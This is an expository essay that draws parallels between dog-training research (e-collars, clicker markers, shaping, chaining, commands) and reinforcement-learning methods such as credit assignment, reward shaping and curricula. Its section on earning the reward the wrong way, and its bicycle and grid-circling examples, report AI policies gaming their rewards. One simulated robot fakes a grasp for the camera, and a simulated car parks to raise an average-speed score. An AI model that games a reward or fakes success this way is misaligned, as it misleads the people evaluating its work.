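Early in training, it seems best to reward every correct response. In one experiment, researchers gave some dogs food after every correct response and others only 60% of the time. Both groups learned equally fast, but the dogs rewarded less often became more pessimistic, according to *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*. To test for pessimism, researchers typically teach a dog that a bowl in one place holds food and a bowl in another is empty, then put a bowl in between and time how quickly the dog approaches. They interpret a slow approach as a sign that the dog expects nothing good. Later in training, trainers have to reduce rewards to prepare the dog for searches in which it finds nothing.

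### Whether to correct mistakes

Aversive methods use something the dog dislikes, such as a jerk on the leash, a prong collar that presses into the neck, or an electronic collar ("e-collar") that gives a shock when the trainer presses a button. How much trainers use these methods has long varied with the job. Konrad Most's 1910 manual relied heavily on compulsion, but a Vietnam-era manual for detection dogs drew on laboratory research into rewards and kept aversive methods to a minimum, as Hall and colleagues recount. The first head trainer of The Seeing Eye also rejected corporal punishment.

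*Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (DeLeeuw and Williams, 2026) concludes that, with one exception, studies consistently associate reward training with less fear, fewer behavior problems and results at least as good. Much of this evidence is correlational, however. In a comparison of 92 dogs at training schools, those from schools that used mostly aversive methods showed more stress in class and had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva afterward. They were also more pessimistic in the bowl test. But the researchers did not assign dogs to schools, and owners of difficult dogs may have picked the stricter ones.

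*Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) compared three groups of 21 pet dogs, most of which chased livestock or other targets. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers taught one group with e-collars and another without. Trainers from an association that opposes e-collars taught the third group, mainly with rewards. Over five days of training, the third group was the most likely to obey "come" and "sit" at the first command and responded faster than the e-collar group.

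This is good evidence that a dog doesn't need shocks to learn to come when called, but weak evidence about chasing. The researchers measured obedience to commands, not whether the dogs still chased sheep. The third group also had different trainers and trained in a different season. Since the dogs disobeyed only about 3% of commands overall, there was little disobedience for any method to reduce. Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues (2014) published mixed welfare results from the same project in *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs*. According to Johnson and Wynne's summary, the e-collar dogs yawned more and turned suddenly away from the trainer more often, but the reward-trained dogs had higher salivary cortisol.

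DeLeeuw and Williams mention one exception, Johnson and Wynne's own experiment, which they call the only published randomized controlled trial. Its dogs all reliably chased a lure, a strip of plastic that a motor pulled around a field. The trainers used "banana" as the signal to stop, because no dog was likely to know the word. Six dogs got a shock with the word when they reached the lure. For eleven others, the word meant that a treat had dropped into a bowl back at the start. Five of the eleven faced a fast lure from the beginning, and six began with a stationary one.

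All six e-collar dogs stopped chasing within two sessions and passed three tests in the same field. In a new field with a new lure, four of the six passed according to the detailed results, but according to the abstract, 67% chased the lure. No food-trained dog passed any test. Three of the food-trained dogs that began with a stationary lure came back for the treat, but only until the lure moved.

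Every shocked dog yelped. The researchers saw few other signs of distress, but the dogs ran too fast for them to record subtle ones, such as lip licking, and too few dogs provided enough samples for a useful hormone comparison. The researchers had removed two e-collar dogs from the study for exceeding the ethics committee's limit of 20 shocks. The food-trained dogs had one fewer session with the lure, and nobody checked whether they valued the treats enough to give up a chase. A ball or more training time might have worked better.

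Johnson and Wynne also review studies of working dogs. In one, 42 police dogs had to stay at heel while a decoy tempted them away. An hour after training, the e-collar had worked for 39 of them and a prong collar for 32. In another, police and other working dogs that had received shocks looked more stressed than unshocked dogs, even in a park they did not associate with training. New Zealand requires hunting dogs to learn to avoid kiwis before they enter kiwi habitat, and trainers teach this by shocking dogs that touch stuffed or frozen birds. A year later, only 12.7% of 55 dogs showed any interest in the training birds. However, *Response*, part of a published dispute about e-collars, points out that nobody has shown that the training protects live kiwis, since the dogs may have learned to avoid only the training birds.

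Chasing is a special case because the chase itself rewards the dog. A trainer can withhold a reward when a dog sits at an empty tin, but cannot stop a sheep from running. The evidence supports using rewards to teach a dog what to do. It also suggests that an expert can use shock to stop a dangerous chase quickly, but it does not show that slower reward training would fail.

### The problem that a marker solves

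Suppose a dog reaches the tin with TNT and sits with its nose toward it, as the trainer wants. Two seconds later it looks around at the trainer, and a second after that it shuffles backward to catch the ball. The trainer meant to reward the sit, but the ball came right after the shuffle. Next time the dog may sit farther from the tin, already looking over its shoulder. If it still gets the ball, the habit grows stronger.

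A marker is a brief signal, such as the sound of a handheld clicker, that tells the animal which moment earned the reward. The trainer first teaches the animal what the click means by following it with food or a ball several times. In the example, the trainer would click as the dog sat facing the tin. The ball could then arrive three seconds later without the dog connecting it to the shuffle. A marker also lets the trainer stand at a distance and reward the dog away from the explosive.

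Despite the popularity of clickers, experiments have often found no benefit. *Function matters* reviewed five studies, and in four of them adding a click to food did not speed up learning or improve performance. The fifth found an improvement, but it also used a tone for wrong responses, so the click may not have been the cause. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, trained shelter puppies with food alone, food after a click, or food after the spoken sound "chee". When the puppies had to sit for increasingly long periods, food alone worked better than the spoken sound, and the click fell in between without differing significantly from either. In two experiments on touching objects with the nose, the three methods worked about equally well. However, Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), in *What’s in a Click?*, combined studies of several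 species and reported a medium-sized effect.

One likely reason for the poor results is that many experiments used simple tasks and gave the food almost immediately, leaving little delay for a marker to bridge.

### The Auburn experiment

Lazarowski and colleagues tested markers on a task where delay was unavoidable. They took 28 young Labradors from Auburn's breeding program, none with formal odor training, and split them into two groups of 14 with the same mix of sexes and the same average keenness for a ball. One group got a click followed by the ball, and the other got only the ball. Before training, the click group had 20 pairings of click and ball. The ball-only group also got the ball 20 times, while the trainer pressed a silent imitation clicker.

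The dogs learned to sit, then to find a banana-scented chemical in a row of boxes. By the last training step, they worked off leash with the trainer about 2.5 meters away. To alert correctly, a dog had to sit close to the right box within three seconds of sniffing it, face it and hold still for two seconds. The ball took a little over three seconds to reach the dogs in both groups, but dogs in the click group heard the click after about one second. Faster delivery of the ball was therefore unlikely to explain any advantage for the click group.

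Three tests followed. The first used another row of boxes with new distracting smells, and the handler did not know which box was correct. In the second, the researchers hid six targets in a campus athletics building, where a cheerleading camp distracted one dog so badly that they left that dog out. In the third, no dog got a ball, but the click group still heard clicks.

| Measure | Click and ball | Ball only | Significant difference? |
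|---|---|---|---|
| Trials to finish the last training step | 36 | 68 | Yes |
| Targets found in the box test | 94% | 98% | No |
| False alerts in the box test | 7% | 7% | No |
| Dog faced the right box | 92% | 69% | Yes |
| Distance from the right box | 43 cm | 53 cm | Yes |
| Unaided alerts in the building, out of 6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | No |
| Building alerts that pointed at the target | 59% | 38% | Yes |
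| Targets found with no ball | 98% | 85% | Yes |

The click made the dogs' alerts more precise, but it did not reduce false alerts or help the dogs find more odor targets in the building. It also made no significant difference in the earlier training steps, when the trainer could stand closer and the rules for a correct alert were looser.

The ball-only dogs made the mistakes a late reward would produce. They often looked up or back at the trainer, or backed away to catch the ball, and one dog began lifting a paw whenever it alerted. Psychologists call such habits superstitious, because the animal repeats something that happened to come before the reward but did not earn it.

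The experiment has some weaknesses. Five ball-only dogs went on to the tests without meeting the standard for the last step, which probably widened the gap between the groups. One expert did all the training and knew which group each dog was in. The no-ball test shows that a click can keep a dog working for ten trials without a ball. But the click group still got feedback, so the test does not show how long the behavior would last without any. Even so, the experiment is useful evidence for trainers who need a precise alert from a distance.

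### How a program assigns credit

A reward-trained program has the same problem as the dog that shuffled backward. Suppose the robot with the TNT sensor from the opening section stops at the right tin, turns toward its operator, rolls back a little, and then receives a reward of 1. At each point it was equally likely to do something else, and only the stop mattered.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.81 for stopping, 0.9 for turning and 1 for rolling back. Discounting makes the problem worse here because it gives the most credit to the most recent action. After one update by the simple rule, the robot's chance of stopping next time is 69%, of turning 71% and of rolling back 73%.

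Over many episodes, the accidental credit tends to average out. Sometimes the robot will stop without rolling back, get the same reward, and become less likely to roll back. A simulated robot can practice long enough for this to happen, but a few dozen trials at each step may not be enough for a dog.

The running predictions of an actor-critic program can sort out the credit sooner. Its prediction for a state, called the state's value, is the discounted reward it expects from there on. After each action, it calculates:

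error = reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of the current state)

Suppose the program already has accurate values. After the robot stops and turns, its next action is certain to earn a reward of 1, so the value is 1. Just after the robot stops, the value is 0.9. At the tin, before the robot either stops or walks past, the value is half of 0.81, or 0.405, because the robot walks past half the time and gets nothing.

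| Action | Return | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the tin | 0.81 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.405 |
| Turn to the operator | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Roll back | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

Now only the stop gets credit, even though the reward comes later. The jump in expected reward works much like a click. Lazarowski and colleagues cite evidence that, in animals, a signal for reward releases about as much dopamine as the reward itself. But a trainer who clicks already knows which act was right, whereas a program has to learn this from delayed rewards before its values are useful.

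A designer can supply that knowledge directly by giving the reward as soon as the robot stops. This is the closest equivalent of a marker, but the robot may find a way to collect the reward repeatedly without doing the job. Alternatively, a second network can find the right moment. In 2019, Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published RUDDER, a method that trains a network to predict the final return and then moves the reward back to the step where the prediction changed. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays.

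### Does a policy receive its reward?

Some AI safety researchers argue that comparing reward to treats is misleading because a model never receives its reward. In the simplest kind of training, the model acts for a while, then a separate procedure scores the record of what it did and adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward is not one of the model's inputs. On this view, reward selects behavior, and it is a mistake to assume that the model wants it. The argument compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do, killing the others, and repeating this until all the dogs sit, without ever giving any of them a biscuit.

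Gradient descent corrects one network directly, so it is closer to operating on a single dog's brain after every attempt than to breeding dogs. Critics also point out that a dog's brain never gets the biscuit either. The biscuit goes to the stomach, and signals from the mouth and nose help to change the brain.

These objections defeat the breeding analogy, but not the main point that training by reward does not by itself make a policy seek reward. Whether a policy has access to reward depends on its design. In an actor-critic program, the part that estimates value learns directly from the reward and often shares layers with the policy. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns to predict rewards and uses the predictions to plan its moves. In 2016, two research groups built agents that can reasonably be said to receive reward, because they take their previous reward as an input. This lets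 them adapt to a new task without changing their parameters.

Unlike a dog, an ordinary policy does not get full or hungry, so an engineer cannot make it more motivated by depriving it of rewards beforehand. An actor-critic program learns less from a reward it fully expects, but only because the prediction error is zero. If the task changes, it can learn from the same reward again. Multiplying every reward by ten acts like a larger step size in the simple update rule. Once the engineer fixes the policy's parameters, switching off the reward function does not change how the policy behaves.

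Punishment differs even more between animals and programs. Suppose a robot is right half the time, and its designer gives 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.5, so a program that predicts the average has errors of +0.5 and −0.5. If the designer instead gives 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, the average is −0.5 and the errors are the same. For the learning rule, withholding a treat is therefore equivalent to giving a shock, but dogs react differently to the two, as the yelps in Johnson and Wynne's experiment show. The equivalence no longer holds if the policy can affect how long an episode lasts, because with a penalty at every step, it may learn to end the episode as quickly as possible.

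### Earning the reward the wrong way

The Auburn dog gained nothing by lifting its paw, but a learner can also find a way to get the reward without doing what the trainer wanted. The best-known animal examples are anecdotes, not controlled studies. In 1908, The New York Times reported that a Newfoundland dog in Paris was given a beefsteak for pulling a child out of the Seine, and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. In 2003, Anuschka de Rohan described in The Guardian a dolphin in Mississippi named Kelly, whose trainers gave her fish in exchange for litter from the pool. Kelly hid paper under a rock and tore off one piece at a time. In both cases, people rewarded the visible result regardless of how the animal produced it.

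Researchers have documented similar behavior in machines more carefully. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method that rewards a policy based on which of two short video clips people prefer. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips were much like a trainer who can reward only what they see from where they stand.

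In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained a policy to drive a car in simulated traffic merging onto a highway. They wanted shorter journeys but rewarded higher average speed. A sufficiently large network learned to keep its car still on the on-ramp, which raised the average by letting the highway traffic move faster. Smaller networks did not learn to do this, so a reward that seems safe with a weak policy may fail with a more capable one.

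The parked car did exactly what it was rewarded for, so its designers needed a better reward. Instinctive drift is almost the reverse, because the Brelands' raccoon delayed its own food.

### Six proposals from operant conditioning

A neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years has proposed six lessons from that work for training language models. These proposals are untested, and some apply more than others to nonlinguistic policies.

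The most directly useful technique is *marking*, which means giving feedback at the point where the model went right or wrong instead of scoring only the finished answer. For game-playing models and robots, rewards for individual steps already do this, addressing the credit assignment problem described above.

Another is to teach an *escape behavior*. When a rat chooses the wrong door, the trainer shows it where the treat was and immediately repeats the trial. This should carry over well to AI training, because an engineer can return a simulator to exactly the same state. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell tested a related method. They let a program drive in a racing game, had an expert supply the right steering for the situations it got into, and retrained it on those corrections. After several rounds, the program stopped falling off the track.

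Two proposals aim to teach the learner which cue to respond to. To prevent *under-generalization*, in which a dog sits only in the park where it had its lessons, the trainer varies everything that should not matter. The trainer also mixes in similar cues that call for a different response, so that the dog does not *over-generalize* and sit at any word. Neither method depends on language, so a designer can use both to train a robot by changing its surroundings.

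*Training when young* is more doubtful. The neuroscientist finds that newly weaned rats learn more reliably than adults and suggests starting feedback on behavior very early in a model's training. But many nonlinguistic policies are already trained on reward from the first step. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues showed that reward-trained policies can rely too heavily on their first experiences, and that periodically resetting part of the network improved results.

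The last proposal is to prevent *extinction* by continuing to reinforce good behavior after training ends. This is necessary for a robot that keeps learning on the job, though not for a policy with fixed parameters.

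## Building a complex behavior in steps

A trainer can mark only what the animal has already done. An untrained dog may sit by chance, but it will not happen to search a building, sit within three seconds of smelling an explosive and hold still facing it. Trainers build such behavior by shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to it.

### The procedure

The trainer first decides exactly what the finished behavior looks like, then finds something the animal already does that could lead to it. The trainer then sets a criterion, the least the animal must do to earn a reward. When the animal meets the criterion most of the time, the trainer raises it, and when the animal keeps failing, the trainer lowers it.

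Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 magazine article, gives the example of teaching a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. If the dog sits still, the trainer first rewards any movement. The trainer then rewards only turning toward the cupboard, then only moving closer, and then only movements that bring the nose near the handle. If the trainer withholds food too long while waiting for the dog to approach, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to reward facing it again. Skinner thought even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

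The method depends on variation between repetitions. A dog that gets food for raising its head will raise it to a slightly different height each time. If the trainer starts to reward only the highest lifts, the average height goes up, and the dog begins to raise its head higher than it ever did at the start.

### Agnes and the wall

Skinner's early laboratory rats learned from automatic equipment. He first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, where he, Keller Breland and another student taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a toy bowling alley. Peterson writes in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that Skinner had probably never taught a dog to dance when he explained in 1951 how easily one could do it.

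Joseph Roddy, a writer for the American magazine *Look*, asked Skinner to prove it and brought a young Dalmatian called Agnes, whom he wanted to run up a wall. Skinner first taught Agnes that a cube of beef followed each flash of the photographer's camera, which also got her used to the flash. He then used the flash to mark the behavior he wanted, so the magazine got a picture of every step. He taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge how high her head went. According to Stale Cheerios' *Shaping challenges*, an animal trainer's account of the photographs, he first rewarded Agnes for approaching or looking at the wall, then for raising her head, then for raising her head and shoulders, until she was jumping. Roddy reported that this took 20 minutes. Skinner's colleague Charles Ferster then taught her to open a kitchen wastebasket by stepping on the pedal.

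Training one dog in one afternoon shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show how fast it usually works. Peterson points out that Dalmatians are notorious jumpers and doubts that every breed could have done this in 20 minutes. The stripes may also have helped. Skinner had put them up for his own use, but Agnes seems to be jumping at them in the photographs, so they had probably become a cue. Maccoby reported in *Skinner Calls Mag. Article's Quotes 'False'* that Skinner called the article "very inaccurate". Skinner complained mainly about misquotation, and neither he nor Ferster disputed the jump, though Ferster said they had faked one picture, of a paw on a playing card, at Roddy's insistence.

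### From one odor to a whole building

A detection dog's training has many more steps. Lazarowski and colleagues documented them unusually well in the Auburn marker experiment, setting a written criterion for each. The last column of the table gives the average number of trials for the dogs trained with a click.

| Stage | What the dog had to do | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | Sit within 3 seconds of the spoken command | 52 |
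| Step 1 | Find the odor among three boxes and hold its nose at the hole for 2 seconds | 39 |
| Step 2 | Sit within 10 seconds of sniffing the right box out of five | 40 |
| Step 3 | Ignore other smells, sit within 3 seconds and face the box | 45 |
| Step 4 | Do the same off leash, away from the trainer, and hold still for 2 seconds | 36 |

The equipment changed along with the criterion. In the early steps, the boxes were 72 cm tall with a hole at nose height, so a dog could sit without moving its nose away from the odor. Low boxes replaced them in step 3. The dogs needed only about 210 trials in total, not counting some introductory sessions.

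When the dogs then searched a real building, 16 of 27 sat at the first target without help. Of the other 11, nine clearly noticed the odor, for example by stopping or turning their heads, but stayed standing. They still recognized the smell in the new place but had not yet learned to sit in response to it there. The trainer told them to sit and rewarded them.

*Training Dogs for Explosives Detection* (Phillips, 1971), a manual for the US Army, describes a different order. A handler held jars under the dog's nose and fed it after each jar that contained the practice odor, whatever the dog did. Over 196 presentations, the ratio of jars without the odor to jars with it rose from 1:2 to 9:1. The handler required the dog to sit only after this stage, and at first pressed down on its hips. To give the dog practice with faint odors, the handler reduced the hole in the jar lid from three-eighths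 of an inch to less than a sixteenth. In room searches, the handler placed the jars in plain view at first, then in open boxes, and finally out of sight. The handler then added more rooms, and eventually rooms with nothing in them. The pilot project behind the manual used eight dogs and did not compare this order with any other.

### Chaining

A finished search is a chain, a series of behaviors in which completing one cues the next. The dog searches, smells the target, sits, stays still and gets its ball. In forward chaining, the trainer teaches the behaviors in the order the animal will perform them. In backward chaining, the trainer starts with the last behavior and works back toward the first.

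To teach a dog to fetch dropped keys by backward chaining, the trainer starts with the last link, releasing the keys into the handler's hand. The trainer puts the keys in the dog's mouth, offers a hand and rewards the release with food. Next, the dog has to carry the keys one step before releasing them, then carry them across the room, then pick them up first. Each new link leads into something the dog already does well and that reliably ends in food, so the familiar part works somewhat like a click, rewarding the new link before the food arrives. In forward chaining, the trainer gives food for the pick-up at first, then only for the carrying, so the dog has to keep picking up the keys after this has stopped earning food directly.

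Comparisons have not shown backward chaining to be clearly better than forward chaining. Sarah Slocum and Jeffrey Tiger tried both with children in 2011 and found them about equally efficient. Some tasks are also awkward to teach in one of the two orders. Skinner taught pigeons tunes on a toy piano by first getting the bird to press one key, then rewarding only a complete two-note sequence, then adding notes up to four or five. Detection training mixes the two orders. In Phillips's program, dogs first learned that the smell led straight to food, then learned to sit after smelling it to get the food, and learned to search last, although a finished dog searches first.

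### Steps that are too large, and steps that stick

A step is too large if the animal's success rate drops and does not recover. An animal that earns few rewards is undergoing extinction, so behavior it had already learned may fade too. In odor work, the signs are that the dog misses targets, sits at the wrong jar or stops sniffing. Phillips told trainers to go back at once to a task the dog could do, before the errors became a habit, and to work forward again from there.

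Trainers disagree about how much success is enough to move on. Phillips wanted nearly 100%. Auburn's dogs had to sit correctly in eight of ten trials. *Egg masses as training aids for spotted lanternfly Lycorma delicatula detection dogs* describes a program that added another decoy once a dog succeeded more than 80% of the time. These thresholds are conventions, and a dog can sometimes progress without meeting them. Four Auburn dogs failed to meet the criterion for step 3 within ten sessions but moved on anyway, and three of them passed step 4, which was harder.

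Some behaviors need no shaping. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit up a disc just before giving pigeons grain, whatever the birds did, and the pigeons began pecking the disc. Like the Brelands' animals, they treated a signal for food as if it were food, but here the experimenters wanted the inherited behavior.

The opposite mistake is to reward an intermediate step for so long that the animal settles on it. This is harder to spot because the success rate looks excellent. The warning sign is that the animal's attempts have become identical, which leaves the trainer no better version to reward. Raising the criterion slightly usually helps, since animals tend to vary their behavior for a while when a familiar reward stops coming. An unwanted action can become a habit in the same way. Phillips warned that a dog may paw at the jar while it waits for its food, which could be fatal with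 a real bomb, and that the pawing may become extremely difficult to break if the handler gives the food anyway.

### What machine learning calls reward shaping

AI researchers borrowed the word "shaping" from psychology but usually use it differently. In reward shaping, the designer adds a bonus F to the task reward R. The program trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it by R alone. The bonus is meant to guide a program that would otherwise have to reach the goal by chance before receiving any reward.

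Skinner stopped rewarding Agnes for looking at the wall once she had begun to raise her head. In AI training, a bonus for an early step normally stays in force throughout, so the program can keep collecting it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they tried to train a simulated bicycle rider to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the rider kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 meters.

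A small example shows why circling can increase the return. A robot on a square grid has to reach a charging station three steps away, two squares east and one square north. The only reward is 10 for reaching the station, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route is east, north, east, and its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 4 for every step that brings the robot closer, and nothing for steps that take it farther away. The direct route earns 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84 in bonuses, which raises its total to 18.94. But the robot can also go east, north, west and south, which brings it back to its start. The first lap earns 4 + 3.6 + 0 + 0 = 7.6, and each further lap is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times the one before. Circling forever earns 7.6 / (1 − 0.6561) = 22.10, which is more than the direct route earns, even though the robot passes beside the charging station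 on every lap.

### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state brings a bonus, and moving back costs something. For a robot that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to:

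[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the robot started, which no policy can change. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

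In the example, let the potential be −4 times the distance to the station. It is −12 at the start, −8 one step closer, −4 two steps closer, and 0 at the station. The direct route now earns bonuses of 4.8, 4.4 and 4, which total 12 after discounting. A lap of the circle earns 4.8 and 4.4, then loses 3.2 and 2.8, for a discounted total of 4.13. Endless laps therefore also total 4.13 / 0.3439 = 12.

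| Reward | Direct route | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8.10 | 0 |
| With 4 for each step closer | 18.94 | 22.10 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 20.10 | 12.00 |

A single lap still earns a net bonus, but circling cannot earn more than the 12 that every other policy gets, so the direct route keeps its original lead of 8.1.

Klassen sets out a proof that covers the robot's choice in any state, including when the results of an action are uncertain. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible outcomes:

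Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The middle terms equal F, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F and must be the set of action values for that task. Within a state, Φ(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting it from the action values doesn't change their ranking.

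### The conditions, and what the theorem leaves open

The potential must depend only on the state, stay fixed during training and have finite limits, and the bonus must use the same γ as the task. In tasks that end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish if the episode stops early, so designers usually set the potential to zero wherever an episode can end. Suppose the robot could also fall into a ditch after one step, ending the episode, and the designer had given the ditch a potential of 20. Falling in would earn 0.9 × 20 + 12 = 30, more than reaching the station. Without discounting (γ = 1), the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

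Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the task reward, will make a bad policy the best one in at least one task. A designer who knows how a particular task works may have more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

The theorem does not guarantee that the bonus will help. A potential that rises toward a dead end leaves the best policy unchanged, but it will send the robot the wrong way for much of its training. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train a policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several standard algorithms, such a bonus leads to the same updates as starting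 the program with Φ as its first guess at the values. In this respect, the bonus is more like a head start than like a trainer who keeps raising the criterion.

Potential-based bonuses may not speed up learning much on a complicated robot. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that a humanoid learned to walk only marginally faster with them than with ordinary bonuses. But their exact size mattered much less, which makes them easier to tune.

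### Bonuses that change during training

Many recent methods revise the bonus as the program learns, which is a little closer to what Skinner did. In an early test, Laud and DeJong (2002) compared fixed bonuses, changing bonuses and no bonuses on a simulated two-legged walker. They concluded in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* that changing bonuses can greatly improve learning in the right setting.

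*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or other guidance during training. The theorem holds even when the potential changes, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the robot leaves and the new one for the state it enters, because the terms still cancel. Many programs can easily break this rule because they store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program recalculates only one of the two terms with its latest potential, they no longer cancel. Recalculating both restores the right form, but the program then learns a slightly different task each time the potential changes.

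Bahrpeyma also cites a 2025 experiment in which adding the same constant to the potential everywhere changed how well neural networks learned, although in the idealized theory it should make no difference. The proofs concern which policy is best, not whether or how quickly a neural network will find it.

### Training curricula

The closest thing in AI to an animal trainer's steps is a curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the program improves. A curriculum can change the task while keeping the reward the same. Randløv switched to this approach in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000), two years after the circling bicycle experiment.

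In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved to an easier one. Robots that mastered the hardest level returned to a random level, so that the shared policy kept training on easy ground too. Animal trainers use almost exactly the same rule to raise and lower a criterion. The robots learned to walk on rough ground in about 20 minutes, and the policy then worked on a real robot.

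Backward chaining also has a counterpart in AI training. In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained a program on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must perform many correct actions before scoring. They started the program near the end of a recorded human game. Once it matched the human's score from there in at least 20% of its attempts, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until they reached the beginning of the game. The finished program scored 74,500, a record at the time. But they could not find settings that made the method work on two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

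Curricula often fail to beat random practice. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues tested leading methods for choosing training levels automatically, on mazes and simulated robot navigation. The methods either did no better than picking levels at random or needed a lot of tuning to do better. They spent much of the practice on levels the program had already mastered. The researchers got better results by choosing levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the program's current success rate. This score peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%, falls to 0.16 at 80%, and is zero for levels the program always or never solves.

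The 50% target does not suit dog training, because a dog that fails half the time earns fewer rewards and may lose interest in the work, while a program loses only computing time. At a success rate of zero, neither can improve through rewards, because it never gets any.

How much it helps to train in steps also depends on how much practice is available. In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur found that showing image classifiers easy pictures first worked no better than a random order on standard tests, but it did help when training time was cut short or many of the labels were wrong. Those programs learned from labeled examples, not rewards, so the result may not carry over directly to robots. If it does, steps should matter more for a dog than for a simulated robot, because the dog gets far less practice.

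## Commands and feedback as signals

A dog that has learned every part of a job still has to do the right part at the right time. In detection work, the target odor is the cue to sit. In herding, only the handler knows whether the flock should go left, go right or stay put, so a sheepdog needs a command for each movement. *Can an old rook learn new tricks?* (Cornero, Lane and Clayton, 2025) defines a command as a vocal, gestural or touch signal that a human gives to produce a predictable response.

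### Putting a behavior under command

To teach a dog to lie down at the word "down", a trainer first gets it to lie down repeatedly without the word, by shaping or with a piece of food. If the trainer said the word before then, the dog would mostly hear it while sniffing the floor or just before a half-attempt.

Once the trainer can predict when the dog will lie down, they say "down" just before it does, then reward it. After enough pairings, the trainer stops rewarding the dog for lying down without the command. The dog may lie down even more often at first, but it gradually stops doing so unasked and waits for the word. Finally, the trainer mixes "down" with other commands, so that the dog has to respond to the particular word and not just to being spoken to.

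In 1984 Karen Pryor, who had trained dolphins, listed four conditions for what psychologists call stimulus control. The animal performs the behavior promptly on the signal, does not perform it during training without the signal, does not perform it on some other signal, and does not respond to this signal with some other behavior. Many pet dogs meet only the first. Acoustics Today (2017) describes how hearing researchers check for stimulus control by including trials in which the signal never comes and the animal has to hold back. Without such trials, a trainer could miss that a dog that lies down on nine commands out of ten also often lies down when no command is given.

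A dog may learn a more exact signal than its trainer thinks. In *The effect of human command phonetic characteristics on auditory cognition in dogs* (2005), Fukuzawa, Mills and Cooper trained six dogs to obey tape recordings of "sit" and "come". When they changed individual sounds in the words, performance fell sharply. *Domestic Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) are Sensitive to the "Human" Qualities of Vocal Commands* (Gibson, Scavelli and colleagues, 2014) reports that on hearing "chit", "sat" or "sik", these dogs generally did not sit but lifted a paw or turned toward the trainer.

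### A young sheepdog's first commands

A sheepdog's main reward is the work itself, so the trainer has to change the usual procedure and control the dog's access to the sheep. The trainer lets the dog go on working if it stops when told, and stands between it and the flock if it ignores the command.

Training often starts in a small field with a few calm sheep that are used to dogs. If the sheep are at the center of a clock face and the handler is at six o'clock, a young collie with the usual inherited tendencies will run around to about twelve o'clock and hold the sheep against the handler. Shepherds call this position the point of balance. If the handler walks clockwise toward nine o'clock, the dog circles clockwise toward three to stay opposite. Since the dog circles without being taught, the handler only has to name the movement with the flanking commands, traditionally "come-bye" for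 clockwise and "away" for counterclockwise.

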